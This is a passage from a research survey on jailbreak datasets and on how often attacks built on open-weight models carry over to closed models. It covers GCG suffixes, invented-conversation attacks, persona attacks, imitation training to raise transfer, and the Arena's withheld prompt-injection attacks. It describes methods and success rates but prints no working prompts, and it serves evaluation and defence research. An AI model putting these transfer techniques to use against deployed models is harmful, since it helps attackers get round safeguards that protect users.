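Dataset builders often start from other people's datasets. Some of the practitioners Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reuse existing collections, and so do the studies in this section. Panfilov and colleagues took their 50 requests from HarmBench, Zhang and colleagues took their 200 from it, and Wu and colleagues used it as one of their comparison sets. If HarmBench omits a type of harm or contains badly worded requests, all of these results could be affected. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among studies that used separate requests.

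Reuse has a larger effect when a generator learns from old attacks. JailBound trained its generator on public jailbreak datasets. The generator can combine the attacks in them with new harms and subject areas, but its training would not teach it techniques that nobody had made public. JailBound removed exact duplicates before splitting the data into training and test sets, and kept near-duplicates so that the generator could handle different wordings of the same request. This is reasonable if the aim is to produce many variants, but it makes the dataset more like its predecessors.

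If attacks that work on Claude or GPT are rarely published, generators of this kind will have few to learn from. The datasets they produce will then also contain few such attacks, and later generators trained on those datasets may produce few as well.

### What makes closed models hard to collect attacks on

Some attack methods, including GCG and JailBound's search, need gradients and so cannot run on closed models. Others need only the target's answers, but in large numbers. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 150 pairings of an open-weight attacker with a closed target. With 50 requests per pairing and up to 25 attempts at each request, a single attack method could require 187,500 answers from closed models, and the researchers would have to pay for each one. By comparison, JailBound's search made 400 updates to each of 169 prompts, or 67,600 in all, in 1.8 hours on two data-centre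 processors.

A researcher with a fixed budget will collect far fewer successful attacks on the models that are hardest to break. In the competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 8.5% of attempts succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. At those rates, each success takes about 12 attempts on Gemini and 200 on Claude.

Providers also replace their closed models, and nobody outside the company can then check whether an old attack worked on the replaced model. Work that aims for reproducible results, such as AlcaTRAz, therefore has a good reason to prefer open-weight models.

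Researchers who attack closed models also face legal and practical risks. Providers' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around their safeguards, and a provider that notices such attempts can close the account. Independent researchers may then lose access to a model they need for other work. Some have called for a safe harbour, in which providers would promise not to ban or sue people who test their models in good faith and report what they find. The problem hardly arises with open-weight models, because the developer cannot see what people do with them on their own machines.

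These obstacles explain why there are fewer attacks on closed models, but many still exist, and the people who have them have often chosen not to publish them. Wu and colleagues, for example, released their code and overall results but withheld the prompts, the records of individual attacks and the trained generator to reduce the risk of misuse. An outsider can build something similar and make new attacks on Qwen, but can't look up which prompts worked on Claude or what they had in common.

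### What the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena released

The clearest example is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the public competition in which participants attacked AI agents built on 13 models. Participants could attack closed models on this scale because the companies cooperated. Anthropic proposed the competition, several laboratories and the UK AI Security Institute sponsored it, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper.

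Participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The organisers selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, for a curated set of 2,679. Of these, 1,722 had succeeded on closed models, including 344 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 337 on the three Claude models and 272 on the two GPT models. The other 957 had succeeded on four open-weight models.

The organisers then shared the results as follows:

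| Recipient | What they received |
|---|---|
| The public | The test environment without the attacks, and 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen and on no closed model |
| Each participating laboratory | The attacks on its own models and on the open-weight models |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | All the competition data |

They also offer to run evaluations on the full curated set for people who ask.

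The public therefore received 3.5% of the curated attacks. The selection rule matters more than the small number released. The organisers had tried all the curated attacks on other models, and they released only attacks that had failed on every closed model. If they had picked 95 at random, about 61 would have been attacks that had succeeded on a closed model.

If an evaluator sends the 95 public attacks to Claude and none of them work, the evaluator learns nothing about how robust Claude is, because the organisers chose these attacks for failing on models like it. Statistical reweighting might correct for this if the missing attacks had been left out by chance. But the public set contains no examples of the most important attacks, those that work on models like Claude, so the evaluator has none to give extra weight to.

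The rule was meant to exclude attacks that work on closed models, but there may be exceptions among the 95, because the organisers generally tried each attack only once on each model. An attack with a 5% chance of success on each of the ten closed models in their transfer test would fail on all ten about 60% of the time. An evaluator who sends the public attacks many times might therefore find a few successes. A new closed model might also be vulnerable to attacks that the older ones resisted.

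The rule also limits what each laboratory can learn. Anthropic receives the attacks on Claude and on the open-weight models, but not the attacks participants developed against GPT or Gemini, some of which might also work on Claude. Only the two government institutes can compare attacks on all the companies' models.

### The case for withholding attacks

The organisers say little about their reasons. They mention preventing misuse to explain why they describe the most widely applicable attacks only in general terms. But there is a strong case for keeping such attacks private.

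The attacks that would be most informative to an independent evaluator are also the most dangerous to publish. Criminals can immediately use a working attack on a commercial model. Software companies can often fix a flaw with a small update and publish the details afterwards, but a language model's tendency to follow instructions it should ignore is much harder to fix, and a fix for one wording may not stop the next. The same attack may also work on other companies' products. In the Arena, one group of nearly identical prompts succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 carried over especially well to other models.

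Keeping the attacks secret also keeps the test useful. If the organisers published all 2,679 attacks, developers could train their models to resist those prompts. The models would then do well on the test without necessarily being harder to attack with other prompts.

The main argument against secrecy is that it does little to stop capable attackers. They can search for attacks themselves, and the 464 participants in the Arena already know the ones they wrote. Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from checking the companies' claims or developing defences against the withheld attacks, and people who find only the public set may assume it is typical. The argument about stopping attackers is weaker for those with less skill, who would gain the most from prompts they could paste in. But the case for secrecy becomes much weaker once providers have retired the models the attacks work on.

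Organisers can share information about an attack without publishing its text. The Arena's organisers published the number of curated attacks from each model and the success rates of 27 general strategies, such as impersonating an authority or claiming an emergency. Outsiders can use this to see what kinds of attack the public set lacks. The organisers also offer to run evaluations on request, which lets people test a model on attacks they aren't allowed to read. But those people would still have to trust the organisers' judge, and they couldn't improve an attack that nearly worked, the way a real attacker would.

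## How often attacks found on open-weight models work on closed ones

An evaluator with only public attacks can still replay them on a closed model. Published success rates range from almost zero to above 90%, and much of that spread comes from how researchers chose the attacks and counted successes.

In the best-known early result, from 2023, Zou and colleagues ran GCG on open-weight models and reported that the resulting suffixes (strings added after the harmful request) also worked on commercial models. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 that found such transfer unreliable. HarmBench's GCG results on GPT-4, also from 2024, suggested the same. The companies have since replaced all the closed models tested in this work, so the old rates don't describe current products.

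### Forty attacks on five closed models

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from three companies. Each attack is an invented conversation in which the assistant already seems to be cooperating, followed by a harmful request, all sent at once.

A small open-weight model, Qwen3 8B, wrote the conversations for 50 harmful requests from HarmBench. After each attempt, a judge scored the target's answer from 0 to 5. A 0 is a full refusal, a 4 is nearly complete instructions that a competent person could use with a little more work, and a 5 is a detailed guide that a novice could follow. Qwen3 8B then received some of the earlier attempts with their scores and tried again, until it reached a 5 or had made 100 attempts at the request.

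The researchers ran this search on four open-weight models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B was the hardest to attack, but the search still reached a score of at least 4 on 90% of the requests and a 5 on 72%. The researchers then sent 40 attacks that had scored 5 on gpt-oss-120B, unchanged, to five closed models. They counted an attack as successful if the answer scored 4 or 5.

With only 40 attacks, chance has a large effect. An exact 95% interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result reasonably well. If X is the number of successes and k is the number observed, the two limits are the rates that satisfy

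Pr(X ≥ k | p_low) = 0.025 and Pr(X ≤ k | p_high) = 0.025

The published counts give these results:

| Closed model | Attacks scoring 4 or 5, out of 40 | Rate | Exact 95% interval | Attacks scoring 5 | Full refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36 | 90.0% | 76.3–97.2% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 | 70.0% | 53.5–83.4% | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 | 70.0% | 53.5–83.4% | 9 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 17.5% | 7.3–32.8% | 3 | 26 |
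| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 | 15.0% | 5.7–29.8% | 2 | 25 |

(The published scores for GPT-5 add up to 39 answers instead of 40, which could move its rate by at most 2.5 points.)

The intervals for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash lie entirely above those for the two Claude models, so that gap is probably not due to chance. The two Claude models differ by a single attack, which isn't evidence that either is more robust.

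For GPT-5 and Gemini, this is strong evidence that attacks found on open-weight models can work on closed ones, because nobody adjusted the attacks to these targets and each attack got only one try. All five models now have successors, but they were much closer to the state of the art than any model in HarmBench.

### How much the 40 attacks can support

OpenAI developed gpt-oss-120B, GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini, and attacks might carry over more easily between models from the same company. If so, the OpenAI results would be a poor guide to other companies' models. But the same number of attacks worked on Google's Gemini 3 Flash as on GPT-5, so a shared developer can't fully explain why the attacks carried over.

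A bigger concern is that gpt-oss-120B also judged the answers, both during the search and during the replay. If it overrated some of its own answers, a few of the 40 attacks never worked, and the transfer rates are too low. If it overrated the closed models' answers, the rates are too high. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may be biased and leave checks by people or other models to future work.

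The low Claude figures are fairly safe from this problem because most of Claude's answers were full refusals, which are easy to recognise. The figures for the other models depend much more on the judge, because many of their answers scored exactly 4. Of GPT-5's 28 successes, 21 had this score, so if the judge scored every answer one point too high, only 7 would still count.

The intervals are also somewhat too narrow. They are calculated as if the 40 attacks were independent, but the search reached a score of 5 on only 36 of the 50 requests, so some of the attacks presumably share a request. If GPT-5 is unusually likely to answer one of those shared requests, that request may count as two successes.

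Finally, the closed models have no baseline. On gpt-oss-120B, none of the original HarmBench requests reached a score of 4, but 48% did when the researchers sent only the last message of each invented conversation, which the generator had reworded. Some of the successes on GPT-5 might therefore have come from the final message alone. They would still be successful attacks, but the invented conversations would account for less of the success rate.

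### Which attacks the researchers replay

The 40 attacks are the best of a much larger number, possibly as many as 5,000 (up to 100 attempts at each of 50 requests). Their 70% success rate on GPT-5 is probably far higher than the rate for all the attempts would be. Selecting the best attacks is reasonable for a study of what attackers could do, since a criminal would do the same. It is a problem only if someone applies the 70% to a dataset whose attacks were chosen differently.

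Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) show in *AutoRed* how much difference stricter selection can make. They had the open-weight Mistral Large write harmful prompts from the point of view of many invented people, without starting from a list of existing requests. They tried a first batch on six small open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families, then trained another small model to predict how many of the six would give a harmful answer to a new prompt. The 820 prompts predicted to work on all six became the "hard" set, and the 6,342 predicted to work on five became the "medium" set.

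Attacks in the hard set succeeded 81.8% of the time on GPT-4o and 43.5% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 77.7% and 29.2% for the medium set. Requiring one more predicted success on small open-weight models therefore raised the success rate by about 4 percentage points on GPT-4o and 14 on Claude. Zhang and colleagues also found that success on several small models helps predict success on other models, but here the benefit differed greatly between the two closed models.

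Diao and colleagues conclude that their prompts transfer across model sizes, across families, and from open-weight to closed models. The first two claims have decent support, because the hard prompts succeeded at least 64% of the time on each of six larger open-weight models. The claim about closed models is based on only two models, and more than half of the hard prompts failed on one of them.

These figures aren't quite transfer rates either, because each prompt was given a predicted score instead of being tested on the six source models. Each prompt is also its own harmful request, so there is no plain version to compare it with. Human-written harmful requests from four public collections succeeded at most 3.1% of the time on GPT-4o and 0.8% on Claude, but those are different requests.

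The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of attack. Lin and colleagues used GCG on Llama 2 7B to build attacks for two public lists of harmful requests, then tested those attacks on GPT-4. They succeeded 27.2% of the time on the first list and 87.0% on the second. The second list may contain requests that GPT-4 was more likely to answer anyway. Testing the same requests without the attack would help to settle this.

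### When attacks do better on the target than on the source

*Jailbreaking with Universal Multi-Prompts* (Hsu, Su and Chen, 2025) tested several attack methods with Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B as the source and three GPT models as targets. One method, AdvPrompter, trains a language model to write a suffix for each request. With Llama 2 as the source, it succeeded on only 5.8% of the test requests against Llama 2 itself, even with ten tries per request, but on 86.5% against GPT-4o.

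A dataset builder who kept only the attacks that worked on Llama 2 would have lost nearly all of those that worked on GPT-4o. The transfer rate would have been calculated from the few attacks left and could have been anything from 0% to 100%. The 86.5% figure is much higher than most other results in the study and would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it heavily.

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of the same pattern in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*. To compare attacks fairly, they required each one to pass a filter that blocks gibberish by measuring how rare each pair of neighbouring word fragments is in a large collection of text. Attacks on Llama 2 7B succeeded less often as the filter became stricter. When it was strict enough to also block 5% of ordinary text, their strongest method rarely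 succeeded more than 25% of the time.

Boreiko and colleagues then took the best attempt at each of 50 requests, whether or not it had worked on Llama 2, and tried it on several much larger models. Success rates on most of these models stayed high even with the stricter filter settings. They suggest that the filter may force the search to find weaknesses that many models share. They also caution that their attacks do poorly on the source model under these settings, so a better attack might give different results.

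Both studies divided the successes by the number of requests, so their figures aren't transfer rates. Suppose an attack method works on the open-weight model for 10 of 100 requests and on the closed model for 60, including 8 of the same 10. The transfer rate is 80% (8 of 10), while the success rate on the closed model is 60%. A dataset of attacks that worked on the open-weight model would omit 52 of the 60 successes on the closed model. A paper could call either the 80% or the 60% "transfer".

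### How many tries and how much harm

Hsu and colleagues also report how often the first try worked and how often at least one of ten did. Their own method, JUMP, builds a set of prompts meant to work for many different requests. The version that transferred best starts from jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Here are some of their results, as percentages of test requests, with the first-try rate in brackets:

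| Method | Source model | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUMP | Llama 2 7B | 91.3 (66.3) | 48.1 (16.3) | 75.0 (31.7) |
| JUMP | Llama 3 8B | 92.3 (66.3) | 51.9 (28.8) | 82.7 (62.9) |
| AdvPrompter | Llama 2 7B | 32.7 (7.7) | 1.9 (0.1) | 86.5 (25.0) |
| AdvPrompter | Llama 3 8B | 85.6 (23.1) | 14.4 (1.9) | 24.0 (3.8) |
| GPTFuzzer | Llama 3 8B | 58.7 (14.4) | 7.7 (0.0) | 1.0 (0.0) |

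With Llama 2 as the source model, JUMP's success rate on GPT-4o rose from 31.7% with one try to 75.0% with ten. If each try had an independent 31.7% chance, ten tries would have succeeded on about 98% of requests. The actual rate is lower because some requests are harder and may fail with all ten prompts. Using a formula to convert a published one-try rate into a ten-try rate, or the reverse, is therefore risky.

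These were ten different prompts for the same request. An evaluator could also send one prompt ten times, which would measure something different. The replay in ContextualJailbreak did neither, so an attacker who kept trying with the same 40 attacks could probably exceed 70% on GPT-5 and 17.5% on Claude Opus 4.7.

The standard for success can change the figure even more. Each of the 40 attacks in ContextualJailbreak had to score 5 on gpt-oss-120B to be included, but needed only a 4 to count as a success on a closed model. If attacks also had to score 5 on the closed models, the transfer rate would fall from 90.0% to 27.5% on GPT-4o mini, from 70.0% to 17.5% on GPT-5 and from 70.0% to 22.5% on Gemini 3 Flash. On Claude Opus 4.7 it would fall from 17.5% to 7.5%, and on Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 15.0% to 5.0%.

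Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues publish both sets of figures, and either can be justified. The lower standard makes sense for safety, because a nearly complete set of instructions for a crime is already a serious failure. But someone who wants to know how often an attack has the same effect on both models should use 5 as the threshold for both. By that standard, attacks succeeded seven times on GPT-5 and three times on Claude Opus, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

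Weaker tests can inflate rates in a different way. Lin and colleagues mainly count an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of standard refusal phrases. Their method, PiF, swaps words in a request for near-synonyms, and by this test it succeeded on GPT-4 for 97.7% of requests. When GPT-4 also had to judge the answer harmful, the rate fell to 63.6%. (PiF can send several versions of a request to the target, so neither figure is the transfer rate of a fixed dataset.)

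### Which model the attacks reach

Hsu and colleagues found that JUMP's success rate with Llama 2 as the source fell from 91.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo to 48.1% on GPT-4, then rose to 75.0% on GPT-4o. The rate on GPT-4 would therefore have greatly underestimated how often these prompts worked on OpenAI's newer model, GPT-4o.

Which source model works better also depends on the target. When Hsu and colleagues changed AdvPrompter's source model from Llama 2 to Llama 3, its success rate rose from 32.7% to 85.6% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but fell from 86.5% to 24.0% on GPT-4o.

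Open-weight models vary just as much as targets. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed attacks among their four open-weight models and counted scores of 4 or 5. These are the percentages that worked:

| Source model | On Qwen3 8B | On gpt-oss-20B | On Llama 3.1 70B | On gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 16 | 64 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82 | – | 70 | 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | 8 | – | 6 |
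| gpt-oss-120B | 70 | 72 | 46 | – |

Attacks from gpt-oss-120B worked on Llama 3.1 70B 46% of the time, less often than the 40 attacks worked on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash. The two sets of attacks probably differed, since every figure in this table is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 attacks per source instead of 40. Still, attacks don't always work more often on an open-weight model than on a closed one.

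The last column also shows that a low rate can mislead. Only 2% of the attacks from Qwen3 8B worked on gpt-oss-120B, so an evaluator with only those attacks might have called the model extremely robust. But the researchers' search succeeded on 90% of requests when they ran it directly on gpt-oss-120B.

The same could be true of Claude. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that Anthropic's safety training makes its models much more resistant to this kind of attack. The two Claude models did resist most of these 40 attacks, but nobody ran the search on Claude directly, and filters in Anthropic's interface may also account for some of the resistance.

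Boreiko and colleagues provide the clearest case of an open-weight model that resists transferred attacks. They replayed attacks found on Llama 2 7B against several GPT models and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time. The attacks worked less often on Llama 3.1 405B than on any of the GPT models. The size of the difference is uncertain because they tested only 50 requests and published the rates as a chart without exact figures. They attribute the low rate to Meta's extensive safety training, and point out that the attacks worked much more often on Hermes 3, which another developer built from the same base model without that training.

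Claude has the lowest attack success rates among the closed models in ContextualJailbreak, AutoRed and JailBound. That agreement is some evidence about how Claude compares with GPT and Gemini on attacks of this general kind. But there is no single open-to-closed transfer rate that an evaluator could apply to a new dataset or model, because success rates vary widely even on one closed model. Hsu and colleagues used the same requests, the same judge and ten tries throughout, and the success rate on GPT-4o still ranged from 1.0% to 86.5%, depending on the attack method and the open-weight model used.

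## Why some attacks carry over and others do not

Researchers have two main explanations for why transfer varies so much. One is that models represent text in similar ways, so an attack that exploits something they share can work on many of them. The other is that a search for attacks can overfit to the source model, producing attacks that rely on details other models lack. Each explanation could apply to different attacks in the same dataset.

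### Shared representations

A model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, called representations, and revises them layer by layer. Two models of different sizes can still arrange prompts similarly. For example, both may place questions about bread close to questions about soup. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested whether models that arrange prompts similarly also tend to be vulnerable to the same attacks.

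They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Their attacks came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, for a total of 10,329 attacks. They sent each attack to each model ten times, which produced about two million answers. A judge based on GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

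For each attack and model, they defined two quantities from the ten scores s₁ to s₁₀:

strength = (s₁ + … + s₁₀) / 10

success = max(s₁, …, s₁₀)

An attack that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times has a strength of 0.09 and a success of 0.9. An attack that scores 0.6 every time has a strength and a success of 0.6. Both count as working on a target, because the researchers set the threshold at a success of 0.5. Large swings like the first attack's are common, and for nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores ranged from 0 to 1.

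To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest representations in each model. Each instruction therefore has 100 links to its neighbours, and the similarity of the models is

similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one

Here is an invented example with four instructions and one neighbour each:

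| Instruction | Nearest neighbour in model A | Nearest neighbour in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Bake bread | Make soup | Make soup |
| Make soup | Bake bread | Bake bread |
| Fix a bicycle | Mend a tap | Mend a tap |
| Mend a tap | Fix a bicycle | Make soup |

Three links occur in both models and there are five different links in total, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

The researchers then calculated how well an attack's strength on one model (the source) predicted whether it would work on another (the target). They used AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attack that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen attack that fails on the target. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The 20 models form 190 pairs, and for each pair the researchers averaged the results from the two directions of transfer.

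When two models were very similar, an attack's strength on one was never a poor predictor of its success on the other, but for dissimilar models it ranged from poor to good. This link between similarity and predictive power was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, though only six models are that large, which gives 15 pairs. The paper charts the correlation but gives no coefficient. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the correlation loose and said that similarity might be a proxy for something else.

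A high AUROC doesn't imply a high transfer rate. Suppose 1,000 attacks work on the source, and only the ten strongest also work on the target. Strength then predicts the result perfectly, so the AUROC is 1, but the transfer rate is 1%. The correlation can help someone choose which attacks to try on a similar model, but not predict how many will work.

### Training a model to imitate the target

Angell and colleagues also tested whether greater similarity causes more transfer. They trained a source model to imitate the answers that a target model from a different family gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in about 5,000 of the source model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. The training data included none of the target's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

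In all three pairs of models tested, similarity rose when one model imitated the other. When Qwen 2.5 14B imitated Gemma 2 27B, their similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. That is equivalent to sharing about 59 of each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours, up from 44. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

This time the researchers measured transfer more directly, as the average success on the target of attacks that were strong on the source. Transfer rose in all three pairs, both for StrongREJECT's attacks and for new GCG attacks built on the source model. This is better evidence than the correlation because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But the training may have changed the source model in other ways, including which attacks were strong on it. The 2025 paper reports no comparison in which the source model imitated an unrelated model. Such a comparison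 would help show whether the source has to imitate the target or whether any extra training would raise transfer.

A listener at Angell's talk also objected that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, but would refuse very different things. Angell replied that harmless prompts make the test harder, so finding a correlation with them is a stronger result. Using harmless prompts helps rule out that the measure simply detects similar refusals, but it doesn't answer the listener's example. Boreiko and colleagues found a very similar case in real models, where attacks worked far more often on Hermes 3 than on Llama 3.1 405B, although the two share a base model.

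### Attacks that fit the source model too closely

Lin and colleagues attribute failed transfer to overfitting. They have a model complete a sentence about a prompt's intent, then remove one word or word fragment from the prompt at a time. The more a removal changes the model's prediction, the more important that word or fragment is to how the model interprets the prompt.

According to Lin and colleagues, the text an attack adds distracts the source model from the harmful words in a request, but the target model refocuses on those words and refuses. In their example of one harmful request, the string GCG added accounted for 63% of the total importance on the source model, Llama 2 7B, but only 35% on the target, Llama 2 13B. The share for the text PAIR added fell from 67% to 43%.

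Even on the source model, the GCG string's share fell from 63% to 40% when the researchers swapped its two halves. An attack that depends so heavily on word order probably exploits fine details of the model it was built on.

The figures come from a single example, though, and fit only part of this explanation. Without the GCG string, the two harmful words had 58% of the importance on both models. With the string added, they had 15% on the source and 26% on the target. The share of the three harmless words in the request was also higher on the target, by about the same proportion (39%, against 22% on the source). So the string clearly mattered less on the target, but the harmful words did not stand out again as they had without it.

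The researchers found the same pattern for the added text across a full set of harmful requests. When they summed the differences in importance between the two models, the total was about 40% higher for GCG than for PAIR, even though GCG's added text was much shorter in the example. GCG's success rates also varied more. Its strings built on Llama 2 7B succeeded between 1.4% and 96.1% of the time on six other models, while PAIR's readable prompts succeeded between 56.2% and 85.6% of the time.

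### When each explanation applies

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) compared types of jailbreak in a later version of their study, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. Persona attacks carried over far more often than attacks that disguise the request with a cipher. They argue that attacks in natural language exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit the quirks of particular models. This agrees with the difference between PAIR's readable prompts and GCG's strings.

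A simpler reason ciphers transfer badly may be that the target model has to understand them. In an example from Angell, a model misread a request with its vowels removed and gave a useless answer. A cipher that fails on a small open-weight model for this reason might still work on a more capable closed model.

The two explanations seem to conflict over closely related models. Llama 2 7B and 13B are probably similar by Angell and colleagues' measure, although neither was among their 20 models. Strong attacks on one should therefore tend to work on the other, but GCG strings almost never carried over. The most likely reason is that Lin and colleagues tuned each GCG string to Llama 2 7B, whereas Angell and colleagues mostly used a fixed collection of attacks that they had not tuned to any of their models. Shared representations may therefore explain more about general-purpose attacks, and overfitting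 more about attacks tuned to one model.

A third study suggests that the request matters too. Earlier research on several open-weight models had found that refusal depends on a single direction in their representations. Removing that direction makes a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, found that three quantities strongly correlate with transfer:

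- how strongly the request activates the refusal direction without the suffix
- how far the suffix pushes the representation away from that direction
- how far the suffix pushes it in unrelated directions

If so, the same suffix could work on a target with one request and fail with another. This may partly explain why Lin and colleagues' GCG attacks did so much better on GPT-4 with one list of requests than with the other.

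### The failure of image jailbreaks

Vision-language models take images as well as text as input. An attacker who has a model's weights can use gradients to adjust an image until the model complies with harmful requests. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tried this on more than 40 open-weight models in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2025).

The attack images worked on the models they were built against and almost never on others, even when two models had the same image-processing component or the same language model. They transferred partially only between models that had the same starting point and slightly different training data, or between versions of a single model saved at different points in its training.

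Neither explanation easily accounts for this. If shared representations were enough, two models with the same language model should be vulnerable to more of the same images. If the images failed because they overfitted a single source model, building them against several models at once should have helped. This helped only when the models were all very similar to the target.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) suggests that whether an attack carries over depends on how it enters the model. Language models all take in text as the same kind of discrete symbols, but images pass through a connecting component specific to each model, so the same picture can become very different numbers in two models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, the conference version, therefore treats an image jailbreak as an attack on one model's internal representations.

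The researchers tested the idea on text-only models by changing the models' representations directly. These attacks worked on the targeted model and failed on others. In vision-language models, attacks of this kind could carry over if the models' representations were similar enough just after the connecting component, where the image enters the language model. Similarity may therefore matter for images too, but only if it is measured at that point.

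Lin (2025) extends the overfitting explanation to images in a later thesis, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*. Lin argues that image jailbreaks rely on features specific to the source model, so small changes can stop them from working, and that making them less sensitive to change helps them transfer. But in JailBound, the more sensitive text prompts transferred better, so an evaluator can't assume that a stable attack is more likely to transfer.

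If a closed model resists image jailbreaks built on open-weight models, that is very weak evidence that it is robust, because a model as vulnerable as the open-weight ones would probably resist most of these jailbreaks too.

### Models from the same developer

An evaluator who wants to test GPT or Gemini could build attacks on an open-weight model from the same company, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma. This may work because models from the same family had more similar representations in Angell and colleagues' study. Angell suggests they are similar because developers often train them on the same data or train one to imitate another.

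*One Leak Away* (2025) studied an even closer relationship, between an original model and versions of it that had received further training. It used the original model's internal representations to predict which attacks would carry over to those versions. For versions of Llama 2 7B Chat, the predictions were right at least about 75% of the time, even on a version not used to develop the method. How good that is depends on how many attacks carried over. If 70% did, always predicting success would be right 70% of the time. These models also all descend from a known original, whereas outsiders usually cannot tell how much training a closed model shares with an open-weight one.

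Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, assume that models in the same family may have fewer weaknesses unique to each model. They study an attacker who tries several models and needs only one to comply. For each harmful request, they build a separate attack against each model in a group of four, then count how often at least one attack works.

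If successes on different models were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

where p₁ to p₄ are the success rates on the four models. When models share weaknesses, they tend to fail on the same requests, so the actual figure should be lower. These are the results for one image-based attack, as percentages of requests:

| Group of four vision-language models | Highest rate on any one model | At least one success | Expected if independent |
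|---|---|---|---|
| Four different families | 77.7 | 89.1 | 97.6 |
| All from the LLaVA family | 75.2 | 87.6 | 95.1 |

The results were 8.5 points below the independent figure for the mixed group and 7.5 points below it for the LLaVA group. So there is no sign here that the LLaVA models shared more weaknesses than models from different families.

Two LLaVA models of the same version were vulnerable on many of the same requests. The attack method worked for 16.7% of requests on the larger model, 34.3% on the smaller one, and 38.9% on at least one of them, so it must have worked on both for about 12.1%. That is 72% of the requests that succeeded on the larger model, compared with an expected 34% if successes were independent, but only 35% of those that succeeded on the smaller model. The researchers built separate attacks for each model, so these figures show how often the same requests succeeded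 on both. The same attack might carry over less often.

The replayed GCG strings from Lin and colleagues are more direct evidence about text attacks. The source model was Meta's Llama 2 7B, and the strings did worst on Meta's other models:

| Target model | Developer | Attacks that got past refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Meta | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 1.7 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 27.2 |
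| Vicuna 13B | Independent researchers | 92.3 |

This test detected only standard refusal phrases, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, because answers rated separately for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 averaged 1.05 on Llama 2 13B and 3.23 on Vicuna.

GCG succeeded 30.0% of the time when Mazeika and colleagues ran it directly on Llama 2 13B, though they used different requests and a different judge.

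The evidence that attacks carry over better between OpenAI's own models is mixed. In ContextualJailbreak, gpt-oss-20B was a better source of attacks on gpt-oss-120B than Qwen or Llama was, but attacks from gpt-oss-120B worked no better on GPT-5 than on Gemini 3 Flash. Having the same developer as the target might be a reason to include a model among several sources, but it isn't a good reason to rely on that model alone.

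### Measuring similarity to a closed model

Evaluators would ideally build attacks on the open-weight models most similar to the closed target, but outsiders cannot use Angell and colleagues' similarity measure because it requires the target's internal representations. All the models in their 2025 study were open-weight, and the abstract of the 2026 version also describes only open-weight models, so it is uncertain whether the relationship they found extends to Claude, GPT or Gemini.

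The imitation method avoids part of this problem because it requires only the target's answers to harmless instructions. Angell and colleagues had in mind an attacker who wants to avoid sending many harmful requests to a proprietary model. An evaluator could also use the method, by training an open-weight model on a closed model's answers and then building attacks on the open-weight model. They couldn't check directly whether the two models had become more similar, but they could build attacks before and after the training and compare how well both sets work on the closed model.

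A provider could also measure how similar its closed model is to several open-weight models and publish the results without releasing the weights. High similarity would be a good reason to test the closed model with attacks that are strong against the open-weight one. Low similarity would be less informative, because Angell and colleagues found that an attack's strength on one model sometimes predicted its success on another even when the two models were dissimilar.

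## Whether the dataset contains the attacks that matter for closed models

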